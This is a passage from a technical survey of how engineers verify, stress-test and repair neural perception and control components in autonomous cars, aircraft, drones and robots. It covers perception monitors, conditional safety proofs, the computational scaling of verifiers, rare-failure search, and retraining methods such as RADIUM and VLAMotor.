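A monitor can detect some perception errors by checking whether estimates are consistent over time. If a car approaches an obstacle at 10 m/s, the estimated distance should shrink by about 1 metre every tenth of a second, so a sudden jump indicates an error. In the braking example, though, glare adds a constant 3 metres to every estimate. The estimates still shrink at the right rate, and the monitor detects nothing. A radar measurement would reveal the error, provided that glare does not affect the radar too.

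An alarm also has to come while a safe action is still possible. An aircraft on approach can abort the landing, and a taxiing aircraft can slow down, but a car that is 8 metres from an obstacle and needs 10 to stop gains little from a warning. Frequent false alarms are also risky, since each one may trigger an abrupt stop or lead operators to ignore the next.

If the monitor is a neural network, it needs fresh tests like any other learned component. A change in conditions may also cause the monitor and the perception network to make errors at the same time, particularly if both use the same camera.

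### Arguments for and against conditional proofs

A proof that depends on perception gives engineers a requirement they can test the camera-based estimates against. Li and colleagues describe this contract as a specification for components that otherwise have none. A human pilot could fly the approach while the camera records images and an accurate positioning system records the true state. Engineers could then check the estimates against the contract before the automatic system controls a real aircraft. If they replace the controller, they can keep the images and repeat the calculation, as long as the aircraft stays within the states they sampled.

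Testing directly whether landings are safe can bound the failure rate as tightly as testing perception and applying the theorem. Suppose every estimate stays within the contract in 300 fresh random landings. If the rest of the model is correct, the theorem implies that all 300 are safe, which bounds the failure rate at about 1%. Observing 300 safe landings gives the same bound without the theorem, and is easier to achieve because a landing can be safe even if some estimates fall outside the contract. The proof is more useful where direct tests are dangerous or where engineers need to know how much perception error the system can tolerate.

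Critics can fairly object that readers focus on a theorem's conclusion even when nobody has tested its premise. For example, the probabilities that Ma and colleagues certify depend on an unmeasured distance between real and generated images. They acknowledge that their work is limited to small greyscale images and few random components, but a reader who looks only at the plotted probabilities could mistake them for the probability that a real car is safe.

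If the distance is fixed in advance, a single new camera image outside it would refute this premise. But 300 independent new images within it would show, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than 1% of such images lie outside.

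## How far the methods scale

The systems that engineers have verified or repaired so far are small in at least one respect. The number of state variables and the size of the observation mainly limit verifiers, which have to cover every case. Falsifiers only have to find one bad case, and their main limits are the computation each simulated run needs and the rarity of the remaining failures.

### State variables

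A grid that divides each variable into ten intervals has 10⁶ cells for a system with six variables, such as the landing aircraft, and 10¹² for one with twelve, such as the racing drone. Chakraborty and Bansal took about 6.5 hours to map the taxiing aircraft's unsafe states on a grid of roughly a million points. At that pace, 10¹² points would take about 740 years. Li and colleagues avoided such a grid for the drone by following a tiny set of starting states along a planned path.

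Verifiers that split regions only where necessary need far fewer cells. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, check barrier functions that are themselves neural networks. For motion in continuous time, every state x with b(x) ≥ 0 must have a permitted input for which

(rate of change of b) + α·b(x) ≥ 0

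where α is a positive constant. At the edge of the certified region, where b is zero, this means that b cannot fall. The rate of change depends on the network's slope, so the verifier computes linear bounds on the slope as well as on the value. It divides the state space into triangles, or their equivalents in higher dimensions, and tries to prove or refute the condition on each. If it can do neither, it cuts the region across its longest edge.

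Verification is scaling to larger networks faster than to larger state spaces. The six test systems have only two to four state variables. Verification took from 1.7 seconds for 1,432 regions to 36 minutes for about 3 million. The dReal solver took 635 and 1,820 seconds on two cases that the new method finished in under 6 seconds each. dReal timed out on two others, including a network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons that the new method verified in 145 seconds.

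The lidar drone is a bigger system, with eight variables if you include the estimation errors. Shi and colleagues' proof for it took 0.8 hours and used about 2.7 billion boxes, roughly as many as a uniform grid with 15 cells per dimension. With twelve variables, the same resolution would require about 50,000 times as many boxes and, at the same speed, would take more than four years.

Newer work has not removed this limit. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) finds certificates for randomly disturbed systems with three to five variables, where an earlier method found none. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) uses a graphics processor to speed up verification on six systems, but reports that the computation required still grows rapidly with the number of state variables.

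*SCORE* (2026) scales to 500 variables by giving up proof. It searches randomly for the worst violations of the stability condition and uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to help judge what the search may have missed. The 500-variable example is also linear. Engineers can find a Lyapunov function for a stable linear system by solving a single matrix equation, so the example gives little evidence of how the method would perform on a vehicle with nonlinear dynamics.

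### Observation size

Ma and colleagues' verified camera controller takes 128 pixel values (8 × 16) as input. A full-HD colour frame has 6,220,800 (1,920 × 1,080 × 3), or 48,600 times as many.

This ratio overstates the difficulty if a generator or a geometric model produces the image, because the verifier then has to cover only the few variables that determine the pixels. But it still has to bound every pixel. Estornell and colleagues needed 0.12 to 2.48 seconds, depending on the scene, to bound a 10-by-10-pixel image, and 4.3 to 26 seconds for a 100-by-100-pixel image. If the time grew in proportion to the number of pixels beyond that size, a single high-definition frame would take between 15 and 90 minutes, and the verifier has to repeat the calculation at every time step.

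The bounds also tended to be looser at higher resolutions. Each resolution had its own controller, so differences in the controllers' behaviour may explain part of this.

A tighter bound usually takes longer to compute. Geng and colleagues tested four verification methods on their simulated braking car, with 96-by-96-pixel images. The table gives averages over ten boxes of starting states.

| Method | Time per box | Width of the robustness interval |
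|---|---|---|
| Simple intervals | 0.13 s | 1.96 |
| Linear bounds, fast version | 1.85 s | 0.62 |
| Linear bounds, full backward version | 98 s | 0.23 |
| Star sets | 149 s | 0.21 |

The fast version can check about 430 boxes in 800 seconds, while the full version can check about eight. Geng and colleagues chose the fast version because covering a set of starting states takes thousands of checks, and smaller boxes also tighten the bounds.

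Another option is to shrink the generator. Ma and colleagues first trained a convolutional generator and then taught a smaller, simpler network to reproduce its images. The smaller network takes less computation to verify, but the proof doesn't cover any detail that network fails to reproduce.

### Simulated runs and rare failures

A run of the taxiing aircraft in X-Plane takes about 6 seconds. A run in a learned surrogate can be much faster. For some systems, Geng and colleagues completed 1,000 surrogate runs and all their verification within 400 seconds, so a run took less than 0.4 seconds on average. On Fremont and colleagues' test track, a run took roughly 10 minutes.

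The number of runs depends on how rare failures are. Suppose that a random run fails with probability q, and let N be the average number of runs until the first failure. The first run always has to take place, and with probability 1 − q the search is then back where it began. So

N = 1 + (1 − q)N

which gives N = 1/q.

| Failure probability | Average number of runs | At 6 s per run | At 10 min per run |
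|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 10 minutes | 17 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 17 hours | 69 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 69 days | 19 years |

Each successful repair makes the next failure harder to find. If every round removes nine tenths of the failures, each search takes ten times as long as the one before, and the latest search takes longer than all the earlier ones combined. Dreossi and colleagues' search times for the car detector rose more slowly, from 6 hours to more than 50 over four rounds.

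Running many simulations in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation. A guided search can reduce it, though searching gets harder as the number of conditions grows. If a failure requires each condition to lie in a particular tenth of its range, random search finds it about once in 1,000 runs with three conditions and once in a million with six.

### Repair while the search continues

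*CAT* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2023) builds the search for counterexamples into training. It changes the movements of other vehicles in recorded traffic scenes so that they endanger the driving agent, and it generates new dangerous scenes as the agent learns. The experiments used hundreds of recorded scenes in the MetaDrive simulator. On scenes kept out of training, the agent drove more safely in both the original traffic and the dangerous versions.

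A search for only the worst failures tends to return many versions of the same one, and a policy trained on them can overfit. Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024), in *RADIUM*, therefore draw conditions at random, with a probability that depends on both how likely the conditions are and how much harm they do. The weight of the conditions φ is

p(φ) · exp(−[J* − J]₊)

where p(φ) is their probability density, J is the cost of the resulting run, and J* is the cost at which a run counts as a failure. The bracket leaves positive numbers unchanged and levels off below zero.

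Suppose J* = 10. Rain has a density of 0.1 and leads to a cost of 8, so its weight is 0.1 × e⁻² ≈ 0.014. Dense fog has a density of only 0.01 but leads to a cost of 10, so its weight is 0.01. The sampler will produce both at similar rates, while a search for the highest cost would return only fog.

In each round, RADIUM draws a set of policies that do well under the current set of conditions and stay close to the original policy. It then draws new conditions that challenge those policies. The search starts near common conditions and gives more weight to failure in later rounds. Dawson and colleagues keep searching for failures throughout because a repaired policy that handles all the old ones may still fail under other conditions.

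The set of conditions has a fixed size and changes in every round, whereas CEGIS keeps every counterexample, so a policy could fail again under conditions that an earlier round handled. In hardware experiments, which included a one-tenth-scale car that drives by camera, repair made policies up to five times more robust. Dawson and colleagues prove that the sampling converges to the intended distribution if it runs long enough, but this result does not prove that the final policy is safe.

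### Driving networks of current size

Developers usually train end-to-end driving networks to imitate recorded human driving. A network's errors compound when the car leaves the positions that human drivers occupied. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) measured this for UniAD, a widely studied network. UniAD's path predictions had much larger errors when it drove a simulated car than when it predicted from recorded images, and the gap widened the further ahead it predicted.

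Driving networks such as UniAD can fail often in difficult scenes. *LaWanle* (2026) cites tests modelled on those of Euro NCAP, the European car-safety programme, in which the car meets a stopped, oncoming or crossing vehicle. UniAD collided in 89% of the runs and VAD, a similar network, in 93%. At these rates, almost every run supplies a counterexample, so their rarity is not yet the main obstacle. These scenes are much harder than everyday driving, so the figures are not crash rates for ordinary roads.

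To train on the network's own mistakes, developers need images from positions that no recorded car occupied. They can reconstruct a recorded scene in three dimensions and render it from new viewpoints. The policy-adaptation method lets the network drive in such a reconstruction and keeps as training data only the runs that meet limits on reward and distance, which makes the images more realistic. This filter may also remove runs in which the car strays far from the recorded route, which could include some of the most serious failures.

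*Lao Siji* (2026) used reconstructed scenes to retrain openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. Over three random seeds, the final policy still had 44 at-fault front collisions. A second round of self-correction brought no gain distinguishable from chance. Adding training data did not always help either, since removing one block of additional imitation samples raised the score by 0.033.

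The remaining failures were concentrated in turns. The 80 scenes with turns accounted for half of the score the policy lost, and left turns had the lowest score of the eight scene types. In left turns, 9 of 10 collisions were with crossing or oncoming traffic. A shortage of failures to learn from therefore seems unlikely to explain the lack of progress in the second round.

The timing of the collisions suggests another cause. In 31 of the 35 cases where the human driver's timing is known, the policy was ahead of the human, by a median of 2 seconds. The study's suspected causes are a pace rule in the teacher that supplied the training targets and a minimum speed in the software that runs the policy, but it did not test removing either one alone. If they are responsible, further rounds with the same teacher and software could keep producing the same collisions.

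*SPHINX* (2026) comes closer to the original CEGIS loop. It diagnoses a driving policy's failures, generates executable scenes that match the diagnosis, and retrains the policy on these scenes and the original data. It then tests the new policy and repeats the cycle. Keeping the original data should limit forgetting, but, as with the car detector, the retrained policy may still fail in scenes that the earlier one handled.

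Some developers replace the reconstruction with a learned world model, a network that predicts how the scene will change after each action. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), the company's own report, describes reinforcement learning in such a model and claims substantial improvements in collision rate and scenario completion, also measured in simulation. A policy can learn to exploit errors in a world model, and tests in the same model would not reveal this.

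### Robot policies

A vision-language-action model receives camera images and a written instruction, such as "move the cup next to the laptop", and outputs a robot's movements. *VLAMotor* (Liao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) searches for failures of these models in simulation and turns those failures into training data.

1. Generate many random test scenes with an existing tool.
2. Choose scenes that are far from the training data, and discard those that closely resemble one another.
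3. Run the model on the chosen scenes and keep the failures.
4. Have an AI agent describe what went wrong and assemble a corrected sequence from a library of basic skills.
5. Execute that sequence in the simulator. If it succeeds, add it to the original training data, and otherwise revise it.
6. Fine-tune the model on the combined data.

Step 2 measures distance inside the network, just before it chooses an action. If the internal values for two scenes form the vectors z₁ and z₂, the distance is

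1 − (z₁ · z₂) / (‖z₁‖ ‖z₂‖)

The cosine distance between two vectors is zero when they point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. A large distance between a scene and every training example suggests that the model was trained on few similar scenes. Two tests that are close together would probably expose the same fault.

On four manipulation tasks, 92.33% of the chosen tests made the model fail. This rate measures how well the method selects tests that cause failures, not how often the robot fails in use. Liao and colleagues report that the overall success rate improved after fine-tuning by 49.25% in simulation and 57.50% on real hardware. It is unclear from their abstract whether these are percentage points or relative gains. If a model started at 20%, a gain of 49.25 points would bring it to about 69%, but a relative gain of 49.25% would bring it to about 30%.

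The hardware result is valuable because the models were trained only on additional simulated data. But the training set contains only failures that the agent corrected with its library of skills. Failures that need a new skill are never added, so they may persist through any number of rounds.

A failed attempt may contain many good movements before the first bad one, so *Where Success Breaks* (2026) locates the point where progress towards the goal breaks down and trains the policy away from the errors there. It relies on learned estimates of progress, whereas ReachECO, which also looks for the decision that has to change, uses reachable sets.

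None of these studies of driving and robot policies guarantees that the retrained policy is safe.

### What the cheaper methods give up

Replacing the camera and network with a model of a few variables, as Ghosh and colleagues did, reduces the computation needed for observations and for each run. The result then depends on how well the model represents real perception.

Dawson and colleagues also argue that learned models of the whole closed loop are hard to train to predict rare failures, because it is difficult to include enough failures in the training data. A model trained only on successful attempts may even predict success after a mistake. *WorldGuide* (2026) therefore trains a robot's world model on deliberate failures as well. Some come from disturbed simulator runs, which produce obvious mistakes such as knocked-over objects. Others come from half-trained versions of the policy,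 whose failures are subtler and closer to success. This improves coverage of known kinds of failure, but collecting the failures still requires a simulator.

Splitting a task into scenarios reduces the number of combinations to analyze. If a journey has ten stretches, each with one of four kinds of light, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible journeys. Watson and colleagues' method needs only one model for each kind of light and combines the results. It can miss failures caused by a change in light, such as a camera taking a moment to adjust when a car leaves a tunnel, unless the engineers model that moment as a separate scenario.

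Engineers can also split the twelve state variables into two systems of six, which need 2 × 10⁶ grid cells instead of 10¹². This requires modelling each system's effect on the other as a bounded disturbance. For a drone, this would be a poor approximation, because its tilt determines how it accelerates. The bounds would have to allow for tilts that never occur at a given position, so the proof might fail even for a safe design.

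Gradients through the simulator reduce the number of runs. With 100 adjustable conditions, a search that changes them one at a time needs 101 runs to estimate how each affects the cost. A differentiable simulator can compute all 100 slopes in one backward pass, which typically takes only a few times as much computation as a run. In Dawson and colleagues' experiments, the version with gradients needed as few as half the iterations of the version without, and the cost J of its solutions was as low as a tenth.

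Gradient-based search requires a simulator and a renderer that can compute derivatives, which many established simulators cannot. The search also tends to find the nearest failure, so RADIUM adds random noise to each step. A gradient describes only the effect of very small changes, so it doesn't show whether a detector will suddenly lose an obstacle in slightly thicker fog.
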